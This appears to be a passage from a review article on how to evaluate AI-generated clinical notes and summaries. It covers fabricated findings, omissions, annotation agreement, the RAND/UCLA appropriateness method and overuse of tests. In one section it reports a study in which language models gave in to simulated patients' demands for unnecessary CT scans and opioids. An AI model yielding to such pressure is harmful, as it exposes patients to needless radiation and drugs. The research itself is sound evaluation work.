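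If the visit took place by telephone, reviewers can mark the same sentence as contradicted rather than just unsupported, because the examination was impossible. It may not be clear from the transcript that the conversation was a telephone call, so reviewers also need to know the type of visit. This matters because Fox and colleagues found that commercial scribes have written up examinations for telephone calls.

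Finally, a report can change how certain a fact is. If the report stated that the caller "has" an infection, a reviewer might object that the call established only a probable one. A model can also misread why a record mentions a possibility. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes a physician who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. A model may take this to mean that the physician is actively considering a recurrence. The paper calls this distortion, to distinguish it from fabrication.

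The team used the records of 300 hospital admissions to test what happens once an unfounded possibility is in the chart. One model inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis into an existing note, and others read the record and summarized the hospital stay. The main summarizing model repeated 24.6 percent of the inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition, and 16.1 percent of those that rarely do. It nearly always described them as possible, and stated them as confirmed in at most 0.6 percent of cases. The models therefore repeated an unfounded possibility more often than they presented one as certain.

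A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the insertions and judged that only 14 were possibilities the record did not support. Seven of those 14 reached the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The numbers are small, but they show a weakness in checking a report against its source record. A reviewer who found the diagnosis in the chart would mark the summary's claim as supported, even though a model had put it there.

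Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci also tested the effect of AI-written summaries with no planted diagnosis. When these made up half of the record, a model judge rated the accuracy of later summaries 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was snippets from human-written notes. The effect was consistent but modest, about half the variation between runs of the model.

### Physicians' own notes

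Physician-written text also fails a strict check against the source. Hegselmann and colleagues marked 100 doctor-written summaries from a Boston hospital and found statements that the account of the hospital stay did not support. They note that such statements are common in practice and usually aren't errors. A doctor may include something that nobody wrote down or that appears elsewhere in the chart, or may have changed the plan just before the patient left.

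Models that learn from these summaries don't have that knowledge. The team trained one copy of Llama 2 on the 100 original summaries and another on the same summaries with the unsupported statements removed or replaced. On 20 new patients, the copy trained on the originals averaged 2.60 unsupported, contradicted or incorrect statements per summary and the other averaged 1.55, while the number of missing key facts hardly changed. GPT-4, which saw only five examples, went from 0.70 to 0.40, a drop from 14 statements to eight over the 20 summaries, which could be chance. Both models are now obsolete, but the Llama 2 result shows how doctors' harmless habit of including unsupported statements can lead to errors when a model imitates it.

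A larger comparison, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), had 22 attending physicians review summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. The language models' summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucinations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, a trade-press article that quotes the study. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have known things that were not yet in the notes, but acknowledge that they may also have misremembered.

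Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, largely removed that extra knowledge by having physicians write notes on visits they had not attended. For each of 97 recordings of real outpatient visits in five specialties, an ambient scribe wrote a note, and a physician wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from the relevant specialty, with access to the recording, marked whether each note contained a hallucination. They found one in 20 percent of the physicians' notes and 31 percent of the AI-written notes.

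The physicians had never met the patients, so private knowledge of the visit cannot explain their 20 percent hallucination rate. They may have misheard something, added a customary phrase or drawn an inference that the reviewers rejected. The study doesn't sort the hallucinations by cause, so the most common cause is unknown. The rate also reflects the habits of only five physicians, one per specialty.

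The gap between the two kinds of note is also hard to interpret. Reviewers marked only whether each note contained an unsupported claim, so a note with one counted the same as a note with six. They also rated the AI-written notes as more thorough and less succinct, and a note with more claims has more chances to contain an unsupported one. If each claim had the same chance of being unsupported, the AI-written notes would have needed about 1.7 times as many claims as the physicians' notes to produce the whole gap. Reviewers preferred the AI-written notes overall, by 47 percent to 39 percent, even though more of them contained unsupported claims, so their preferences are a poor guide to which notes have fewer. All the authors had ties to Suki, the company that makes the scribe, and the notes date from October 2024.

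### A rate from seven hospitals

In most of these studies, reviewers marked no more than a few hundred documents. A preprint by Bodanki and colleagues covers far more text, but software did most of the marking. It evaluates Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' charts within Epic's hospital record system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the team collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across a seven-hospital health system. They developed an AI detector on 30 summaries, compared its decisions with physicians' on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector split those 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79 percent as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

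The rate is eight times the 1.47 percent of sentences that Asgari and colleagues reported for notes of mock consultations, but the two studies used different units, documents and markers. The check against physicians also covered only 295 units. The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95 percent of them, which leaves nine disagreements. If about 12 percent of the units were hallucinations, there were only about 35, so nine disagreements could change the rate noticeably.

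The rate alone doesn't show that the flagged units were fabricated, as Yesil Science describes them, because a detector can also flag distorted or outdated facts. The tool used an average of only 5.8 percent of each patient's available notes. If one of those notes listed a drug and a later note that the tool didn't use recorded that it was stopped, a summary calling the drug current would match the notes the tool used but contradict the full chart. How a reviewer labeled the claim would depend on which of the two they checked it against.

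When the team had the tool regenerate summaries, only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs had the same meaning. A reviewer's marks on one summary may therefore not apply to the version the next physician sees for the same patient.

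## Omissions

A good summary leaves out most of its source, so the absence of a fact isn't necessarily an error. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital stays with physicians' summaries of those stays. The model classified 63.5 percent of the sentences as having no counterpart in the summary and 5.9 percent as appearing there directly. The rest were related to a statement in the summary. Much of what the physicians left out was routine, such as notes that a patient had no other symptoms. To mark an omission, a reviewer therefore has to judge both that a fact is absent and that it mattered enough to include.

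### Absent and important

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) define an omission as an important source sentence that the summary does not cover, even in paraphrase. CARE is software that looks for such sentences and shows them to the physician checking the summary. As part of the testing, two clinicians separately reviewed 15 transcripts of office visits and 16 hospital records, each with a summary by Llama 3.3. They labeled every source sentence for importance and coverage, and the team counted a sentence as an omission if a clinician had labeled it important and not covered.

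| | Visit transcripts | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | 826 | 1,808 |
| Not covered (clinician 1 / clinician 2) | 461 / 467 | 1,300 / 1,312 |
| Important | 185 / 196 | 591 / 579 |
| Important and not covered | 27 / 31 | 264 / 259 |
| Kappa for importance | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Kappa for coverage | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Kappa for omission | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The summaries of office visits left out more than half of the transcript sentences, but only about 6 percent of the sentences left out counted as omissions. The 27 omissions the first clinician identified were 3.3 percent of all transcript sentences, close to the 3.45 percent that Asgari and colleagues reported, and 15 percent of the important ones. For the hospital records, omissions were 15 percent of all sentences and 45 percent of the important ones. The share of important sentences is more informative for a physician because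 it estimates how much of the necessary information is missing from the summary.

The clinicians agreed less about omissions than about importance or coverage, since a disagreement on either one can change the omission label. On the visit transcripts they gave the same omission label to 98 percent of sentences, but only because both saw no omission in nearly all of them. Positive agreement excludes the sentences that neither clinician marked as an omission. It is twice the number of omissions both marked, divided by the total number of marks the two made. The clinicians made 58 marks between them and agreed on 21 omissions, so positive agreement was 42/58, or 72 percent. For the hospital records it was 85 percent.

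Such differences in labeling can determine whether a tool meets its own target. CARE's settings are meant to leave no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions unflagged, on average. On the 15 visits, it left 6.7 percent unflagged according to one clinician's labels and 21.0 percent according to the other's. Fifteen visits are too few for a precise estimate, but the software's flags were identical in both calculations, so the difference comes from the labels.

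Written criteria may help graders agree on how important a detail is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models tend to overlook missing facts, two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria and reached a kappa of 0.18. With a rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details, so the rubric may account for only part of the gain.

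Even reviewers who are looking for omissions miss many. In a small trial of CARE, three clinicians completed 75 reviews in which they highlighted important content that a summary lacked. Working alone, they found 50.4 percent of the omissions. When CARE also flagged sentences, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0 percent, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The clinicians' own share rose only to 60.3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. GPT-5 had decided which sentences counted as omissions, so the clinicians may have seen some of the "missed" ones and thought them unimportant. The flags save less reading than the trial suggests, because CARE had to show the reviewer 62 percent of the source to meet its 15 percent target on hospital records.

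### Missing facts, actions and questions

A reviewer can use the transcript to find a missing action, as well as a missing fact like the caller's allergy, if the physician stated the decision aloud. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) describes a note of a simulated pneumonia visit that left out the recommendation to admit the patient to the hospital.

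If nobody proposed the missing action, the reviewer needs an outside standard to identify the omission. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave Kenyan doctors and five language models 507 written cases from nurses. Experienced family physicians scored the advice for omission of critical information, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. Just over half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and all the doctors wrote their answers by hand. The scores also don't show what was missing, such as whether it was a drug or a warning.

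Omissions are harder to handle when the physician never asked the relevant question. In the invented call, the physician didn't ask what had happened when the woman took penicillin, although the answer could decide whether pivmecillinam is safe for her. A reviewer can't mark her reaction as omitted from the report, because the transcript doesn't contain it. The omission occurred in the consultation, and the report could at best state that the reaction is unknown.

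AI scribes sometimes fill in missing information instead of leaving it blank. In their census of three commercial products, Fox and colleagues describe a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. One product recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a colleague to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The census also found notes stating that patients had denied symptoms nobody had asked about. A reviewer would mark these errors as unsupported claims, though they began as missing information.

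### Facts stated elsewhere or implied by the plan

Clinical notes repeat information, so a fact missing from one section may appear in another. In their work on language models that check notes, Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in notes they had corrected and found that 32 percent appeared in more than one place. They then tried to make test notes by deleting every mention of a chosen fact. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, and the others often failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

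Suppose the allergy section of the invented report were blank, but the plan advised against pivmecillinam "because of her penicillin allergy". Some annotation schemes would count this as an omission because they require a fact to be in a particular section. The reviewing models in the census accepted a mention anywhere. When the team re-examined 40 suspected omissions that those models had rejected, 10 had been rejected because the fact was elsewhere in the note. A separate label for misplaced facts is a better solution. A colleague who checks only the allergy section could still prescribe the wrong drug, but the fact only needs to be moved, and marking it as missing would overstate how much the model left out.

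Omissions are harder to judge when the reader could infer the missing fact. If the plan named nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, a colleague might guess that the woman was allergic to penicillin. But physicians commonly prescribe nitrofurantoin to women without the allergy, so the plan would be weak evidence. In the census, one scribe repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. One of its notes contained the advice for gastroenteritis but never named the condition. Many physicians could infer it, but they would be guessing at their colleague's conclusion. The census included 53 findings of this kind, and the reviewing models rated 52 of them highly important.

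Lin and colleagues use a middle label, "indirectly related", for a source sentence that adds detail to something in the summary. If the summary says that doctors removed a patient's breathing tube, a sentence about how they did it gets this label, and OmitEHR does not count it as an omission. The line between "indirectly related" and "not related" is hard to draw. Two clinicians labeled 300 sentences and disagreed on 57, and 33 of those disagreements were between these two labels.

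### An audit of 356 notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* comes from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They reviewed 356 of the drafts from their own visits. To identify omissions, they indicated whether the draft lacked anything they would have included without the AI. They therefore relied on their memory of the visit and their own habits, without a transcript or list of required facts.

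Omissions affected 18 percent of the notes, more than any other type of error. Unsupported claims, which the form calls hallucinations, affected 11.5 percent. Accidental inclusions affected 9.3 percent. These are things somebody said that the AI misattributed or should have left out, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. Physicians graded the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, up to 5 for a serious and imminent risk.

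| Severity | Omissions | Unsupported claims | Accidental inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Notes affected | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) | 33 (9.3%) |

The form also allowed a rating of 0, for an error with negligible risk, but the results count notes rated 0 as having no error. The 18 percent therefore excludes any omission that the physician thought harmless.

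Most omissions were mild. Seven of the 64 (11 percent) were rated 4 or 5, compared with nine of the 41 unsupported claims (22 percent). One of the worst omissions was a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. In the CREOLA study, unsupported claims were also more likely than omissions to be serious, but there were far more serious omissions in total. The seven serious omissions and nine serious unsupported claims here are too few to show which is more common.

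The physicians probably missed some omissions. They completed the form a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and many had presumably seen other patients by then. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a reviewer can recognize a wrong statement by reading it but has to recall the encounter to notice a missing one.

The vendor also measured how much physicians edited 960 of the drafts. They changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words and left 143 drafts (14.9 percent) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. These figures are poor evidence of how many errors the drafts contained. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors with a severity above 0 in the 26 notes they reviewed, yet their specialty had the highest median edit, at 34.4 percent of words. They may have preferred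 a different style. Adding a missing allergy takes only two or three words, so it would hardly affect the measure.

### Why omission shares range from 54 to 86 percent

Three earlier audits reported omissions as a share of all the errors they found. Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write three notes from each of 14 transcripts of simulated visits. Two raters checked the notes against key facts that clinical experts had listed for each visit. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of the same visits to five AI scribes and used the same lists. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read the physician's part from scripts of 11 real visits while one of two commercial scribes ran. The residents then looked for errors in the draft notes.

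| | Kernberg | Anderson | Biro, product A | Biro, product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reviewers found errors | List of key facts | List of key facts | Residents' own reading | Residents' own reading |
| Average errors | 23.6 per case | 16.4 per case | 3.0 per note | 2.8 per note |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 86.3% | 76.3% | 83% | 54% |
| Share without misplaced or irrelevant text | 86.3% | 76.3% | 89% | 72% |

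The omission shares differ partly because the teams counted different types of errors. Biro and colleagues had a category for irrelevant or misplaced text, which made up a quarter of product B's errors, and the other two studies did not. Excluding that category raises the omission share from 54 to 72 percent for product B and from 83 to 89 percent for product A (last row). This narrows the range across the audits from 32 percentage points to 17.

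Omissions also varied by product. Product A made 55 in 22 notes and product B made 33 in 22 notes, although their total errors were similar. These counts are more useful than the shares for choosing between the products, because a scribe's omission share can fall just because it makes more errors of other kinds.

Using a list of key facts greatly increases the number of errors found. Experts decide in advance which facts are important, and raters mark every listed fact that is missing, whereas a resident without a list marks only what she notices and thinks worth marking. This probably explains much of the gap between about 3 errors and about 20. It explains the shares less well, because product A, which residents judged without a list, had nearly the same share as ChatGPT-4.

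Kernberg and Anderson used the same visits and lists, so the 10-point difference in their results can't come from those. Anderson had a separate category for partly correct facts. The scribes it tested also worked from audio, and 19.5 percent of the errors in their transcripts reached the notes. A misheard drug name can put the wrong drug in the note instead of leaving the drug out.

Omissions made up a much lower share of errors in the census by Fox and colleagues, 23.1 percent. Its reviewing models had instructions to reject any suspected error that they could reasonably defend. They confirmed 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications but only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions, since a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't needed. If they had confirmed both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. The census is closer to the Davis audit when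 affected notes are counted, with a confirmed omission in 15.4 percent of notes compared with 18 percent in the audit. The methods were so different that this similarity could be a coincidence.

The proportion of a scribe's errors that are omissions also depends on the task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that could see the medicine packages while a patient's medication history was taken. Only 10 of its 46 errors were omissions. The scribe had a fixed set of details to fill in, such as the drug's name and strength, so it had few decisions to make about what to include. In ordinary consultations, omissions are usually the most common error, as Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) found in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* when they tested seven products on simulated British visits.

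Anderson and colleagues found that omissions were also involved in nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death. Two scribes, for example, left out a pregnant woman's aspirin allergy. All five scribes correctly reported the same 35.8 percent of the key facts and all five failed on another 4.3 percent, while results for the rest varied by scribe. ChatGPT-4 was also inconsistent, reporting only 53 percent of the facts correctly in all three notes of the same visit. A physician therefore can't rely on learning which facts are likely to be missing.

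### What two clinicians made of 250 candidates

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR, software that uses a model trained on physicians' past choices to predict which sentences in a hospital record a physician would include in the summary. For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks the record's sentences and passes the top 100 to a language model, which marks any that the AI-written summary does not cover as candidate omissions. The team compared this with a pipeline in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the importance of every sentence.

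Two board-certified clinicians reviewed each pipeline's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 hospital stays, 250 per pipeline, without knowing which pipeline had produced them. They worked separately and could consult the full record.

| | OmitEHR | Comparison pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians confirmed the omission | 71 | 17 |
| Only clinician A confirmed it | 46 | 42 |
| Only clinician B confirmed it | 24 | 24 |
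| Both rejected it | 109 | 167 |
| At least one confirmed it | 141 | 83 |
| Same verdict | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Positive agreement | 67% | 34% |

At least one of the two clinicians confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's candidates, but both confirmed only 71. Those 71 account for 142 of the clinicians' 212 confirmations, a positive agreement of 67 percent. For the comparison pipeline, positive agreement was 34 percent (34 of 100 confirmations). The clinicians gave the same verdict about equally often for both pipelines, but for the comparison pipeline most of their shared verdicts were rejections.

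The same clinicians reviewed the same patients, so the difference must come largely from the candidate omissions they were shown. The comparison pipeline offered few that both clinicians found convincing, and 66 of its 83 confirmed omissions had only one vote. OmitEHR found 1.7 times as many omissions as the comparison pipeline if one vote is enough, and 4.2 times as many if both clinicians must agree. Requiring agreement also lowers the estimate for the AI-written summaries from 5.6 omissions each to 2.8. A third clinician could have settled the split votes, but the team did not adjudicate them at this stage.

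The clinicians' reasons suggest that importance was harder to judge than whether the summary already covered the information. Of the 179 OmitEHR candidates that at least one clinician rejected, 146 were rejected as unimportant and 66 as already covered, some for both reasons.

The design may have encouraged clinicians to confirm candidate omissions. Each candidate came with a short explanation by a language model, which was instructed to explain what the summary did not state and not to give a verdict. The team included no decoys, such as facts that the summary plainly covered, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate.

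Past summaries are an imperfect guide to which facts matter, because physicians forget things too. Fox and colleagues had language models compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the notes of British consultations, 56 percent of all discrepancies were missing facts. A model that learns from such notes may leave out the same things.

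The review also covers only the sentences that the two pipelines flagged as possible omissions. It shows how many of these were real omissions, but it can't show how many omissions both pipelines missed. Counting those would require clinicians to read the whole record of each stay, which averages about 580 sentences.

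## Unnecessary interventions

A reviewer can't tell from the transcript whether the caller needs a CT scan, because "I recommend a CT scan" is not a claim about the call. The reviewer could label the recommendation "not addressed", but that label would apply to every new recommendation the model makes, including the good ones.

Checking a report against a source can miss bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI tool used in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found hallucinations in 50 encounters (3.4 percent) and harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent), so at least 65 encounters with harmful recommendations contained no hallucination. The physicians also judged the tool's guidance consistent with local guidelines in all but 14 encounters, which include at least 101 of the 115 with harmful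 recommendations. Harmful advice is a broader category than unnecessary interventions, but reviewers have the same difficulty detecting both.

### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a method to measure how often patients had procedures they did not need or missed procedures they needed. Clinical trials cover only some kinds of patient, so experts extend the evidence to the rest. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method.

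The organizers review the research and write a list of "indications", which describe patients by symptoms, history and test results. One indication might be a woman with a first episode of burning and frequent urination, no fever or back pain, and no history of kidney stones. Each indication has to be specific enough that one answer suits everyone it covers. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications to more than 3,000.

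A panel, typically of nine experts, then judges for each indication whether the expected health benefit exceeds the expected negative consequences by enough that the procedure is "worth doing, exclusive of cost". Negative consequences include death, injury, anxiety, pain and time lost from work. Panelists rate each indication from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the panelist can't judge from the description. Panelists use their own judgment and imagine an average patient, physician and hospital.

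Panelists rate every indication twice, first at home without discussion. They then meet for a day or two, and each receives a sheet that shows the spread of the panel's ratings beside their own. They discuss the indications on which they differ, reword any that are unclear, and individually rate every indication again. The moderator doesn't push for consensus, because the meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from misunderstanding or fatigue.

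A procedure is inappropriate if the median of the second ratings is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9. However, if the panel disagrees, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. For a nine-member panel, disagreement is usually defined as at least three ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. The ratings below are invented.

| Patient | Nine ratings of a CT scan | Median | Result |
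|---|---|---|---|
| The caller | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | Inappropriate |
| The caller, if she had a history of kidney stones | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| The caller, if her infection had returned within two weeks | 1, 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain |

A newer test, which works for a panel of any size, finds disagreement when the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2.35 plus 1.5 times the distance between the midpoint of that range and 5. In the last row of the table, the range runs from 3 to 7.6, a distance of 4.6. Its midpoint is 5.3, which gives a threshold of 2.8, so the panel disagrees. The threshold is higher when the midpoint is closer to either end of the scale, because a wide spread there is less likely to mean that panelists would make opposite decisions.

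The two tests can give different results. In one example in the manual, six of 12 panelists gave ratings of 1 to 3, four gave a 6 and two gave a 7 or 8. The older test finds no disagreement because only two ratings are in the top third of the scale, but the newer test does find disagreement, by a narrow margin.

A panel can also rate whether an appropriate procedure is necessary, meaning that it would be improper not to offer it. Many appropriate procedures are not necessary in this sense, but a reviewer should not mark them as unnecessary interventions, because their benefits outweigh their harms and a physician could reasonably recommend them or not.

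The full method is slow, since a new literature review alone takes at least six months of work. Studies of AI-generated reports have used parts of it. Wu and colleagues combined the nine-point scale with definitions of how severe a harm would be. The majority vote that Gourabathina and colleagues used is much quicker but cannot record an uncertain result, because it counts a two-to-one split the same as full agreement.

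### Harmful, useless, costly and uncertain actions

*Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* quotes a definition of overuse that covers only services whose potential for harm exceeds their potential for benefit. The paper's definition of low-value care also includes care with little or no benefit, and over-investigation means tests or referrals that almost certainly won't provide meaningful information. A reviewer told to consider only medical harm will miss some low-value care and over-investigation.

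| Kind of action | Example for the caller | Would the reviewer mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A CT scan, which exposes her to radiation and is very unlikely to help | Yes, if the reviewer counts small and delayed risks |
| Useless | A repeat urine test after her symptoms have gone | Probably not |
| Merely costly | An expensive brand of an antibiotic that is also sold as a cheap generic | No |
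| Uncertain | A test for sexually transmitted infections, since nobody asked about her sexual history | It depends on the reviewer |

The repeat urine test takes up the patient's time and may lead to another course of antibiotics for bacteria that would never have troubled her, even though giving a sample doesn't injure her. The RAND/UCLA question is better for identifying this kind of waste than a question about injury, because panelists weigh inconvenience and anxiety against the benefit, which here is almost none.

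The RAND/UCLA method deliberately ignores the price of treatment. Fitch and colleagues argue that physicians should first settle whether a treatment works, and that patients and payers should then help decide whether it is worth the money. Researchers who want to count needless expense therefore have to ask about it separately. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites earlier work in which language models favored more testing and referral than the treating physicians did, substantially raising projected costs. It also cites a study of primary care in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

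Medical harms are easy to overlook when they are small or come years later. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed language models for unnecessary care. The models gave in to 44.0 percent of requests for CT scans and 27.2 percent of requests for opioids. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the models give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed ones. Human reviewers could easily do the same, so their instructions should name radiation and incidental findings.

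Reviewers also need a category for actions that are justified but not the best choice. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), seven critical care pharmacists decided which drugs to stop in regimens that language models had written for seven invented intensive care patients, and gave a reason each time. They recorded 222 errors for GPT-4. Of these, 140 were drugs they would have replaced or adjusted to improve the treatment, such as a twice-daily pill where a daily one would do. Only 68, less than a third, were drugs the patient had no reason to take. These totals combine seven pharmacists' marks on the same regimens, and the models date from 2023, but the proportions show how misleading a single count of medication errors could be.

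### A cautious recommendation on a thin history

A reviewer should judge a recommendation by what was known when the model made it. If the physician had ended the call before asking about fever or back pain, the report could reasonably have recommended an in-person visit, because the woman might have had a kidney infection. This would be true even if she turned out to have a simple bladder infection. The same visit would be much harder to justify in the original call, where she answered no to both questions.

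Telephoning her again to ask would be cheaper than a visit, but a reviewer who only compares a visit with no visit will not consider it. Protocols could include a label for recommendations that depend on missing information, so that reviewers don't have to call a reasonable precaution either right or unnecessary.

A cautious report can also recommend more tests in place of a treatment decision. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared the advice of two language models with that of a hospital's cancer specialists. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, suggested PET-CT scans for multiple patients. It never recommended palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure, and proposed more investigation instead. The reviewer can ask whether any possible result would change what the doctors do. If none would, the test is unnecessary, even when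 the patient's recorded history is sparse.

### A weak recommendation as firm advice

Guideline panels grade recommendations as strong, meaning they suit nearly every patient, or weak, meaning the right choice may depend on the patient's circumstances and preferences. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested whether GPT-5.2 preserves this distinction. They wrote a short case for each of 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy and asked the model how to manage it. Three specialists judged whether each answer matched the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

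The content matched in 54 of the 59 answers (91.5 percent), but the wording was suitable in only 44 (74.6 percent). It was suitable in 38 of 44 answers for strong recommendations and 5 of 15 for weak ones. When the prompt told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the evidence, the wording was suitable in 56 of the 59 answers. There were only 15 weak recommendations, and the team collected only one answer per case for each prompt, but the gap between weak and strong recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance.

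When an AI-generated report presents a weak recommendation as a strong one, the recommended action is usually still reasonable, because a weak recommendation favors the action. A reviewer can check the stated certainty against the guideline and mark the overstatement as an unsupported claim. The action itself is an unnecessary intervention only if the patient is someone the guideline panel thought might reasonably skip it, such as a frail person with little to gain from another colonoscopy.

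The wording of a recommendation can change what patients accept. *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision‐Making* reports an experiment with written scenarios in which small changes in a physician's phrasing affected people's willingness to have a CT scan of little value. Information about the scan's benefits and risks led more than half of them to decline it at some stage. The experiment concerned physicians' words, but patients may well respond the same way to an overconfident AI-generated report, especially if their physician repeats it.

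### An invented symptom that justifies a scan

Suppose the invented report had also included the sentence "She has a history of kidney stones", which nobody said on the call. The CT scan would then look sensible. A reviewer with only the report would approve the scan, and an expert panel might too, because panelists rate a procedure for the patient as described. Reviewers should therefore check the facts against the source record first, and then judge the plan for the real patient.

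Whether this is one error or two depends on the purpose of the count. Someone correcting the report has to fix both the history and the scan. Deleting only the mention of kidney stones leaves the scan without a reason, and deleting only the scan leaves a false history in the chart, which may lead the next physician to order the same scan. But a researcher measuring how often the model makes poor clinical decisions should count only the invented history, because the model based the scan on it and a scan may be reasonable for a woman with kidney stones.

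The best solution is to mark both the invented fact and the unnecessary recommendation, and to link them if the recommendation would be justified were the fact true. The soft abdomen and the CT scan in the original report are separate errors, because a soft abdomen is no reason for a scan. A study can then report the number of marks and the number of separate causes.

Unnecessary interventions can also result from errors already in the chart. In an experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, diagnoses planted in patients' notes passed into later summaries. A reviewer who accepted such a diagnosis because the chart supported it might also approve the resulting tests.

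### How often models recommend too much

In the largest early study, *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (2024), Williams, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo the history and examination from emergency department notes. They asked the models whether each patient needed hospital admission, imaging or antibiotics. A resident physician with two years of postgraduate training answered the same questions. The table shows how many patients in a representative sample of 1,000 received each form of care, and how many the resident and the models recommended it for.

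| | Admission | Imaging | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care actually given | 238 | 630 | 172 |
| Resident | 230 | 636 | 238 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 951 | 933 | 804 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 805 | 750 | 223 |
| GPT-4-turbo, told to recommend only what was "absolutely required" | 680 | 631 | 187 |

Both models would have admitted most of the patients. But GPT-4-turbo's antibiotic recommendations were closer to actual practice than the resident's, so a model's tendency to recommend too much can depend on the decision. It also depends on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt made GPT-4-turbo's imaging total nearly equal to the hospital's.

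That match is misleading, because the model and the hospital chose different patients. With the stricter prompt, GPT-4-turbo recommended imaging for 128 patients who did not have it and advised against it for 127 who did. Early RAND studies of physicians similarly found that regions performing more procedures did not have a larger share of inappropriate ones, and that a low total could hide both overuse and underuse. Reviewers therefore have to judge individual recommendations, because a model's total number of tests is a poor measure of whether the right patients would get them.

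The study can't show how many of the extra recommendations were unnecessary, because its reference standard was the care patients received, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge may not have been the best care. Some patients may also have needed admission because of scan results that the models weren't given.

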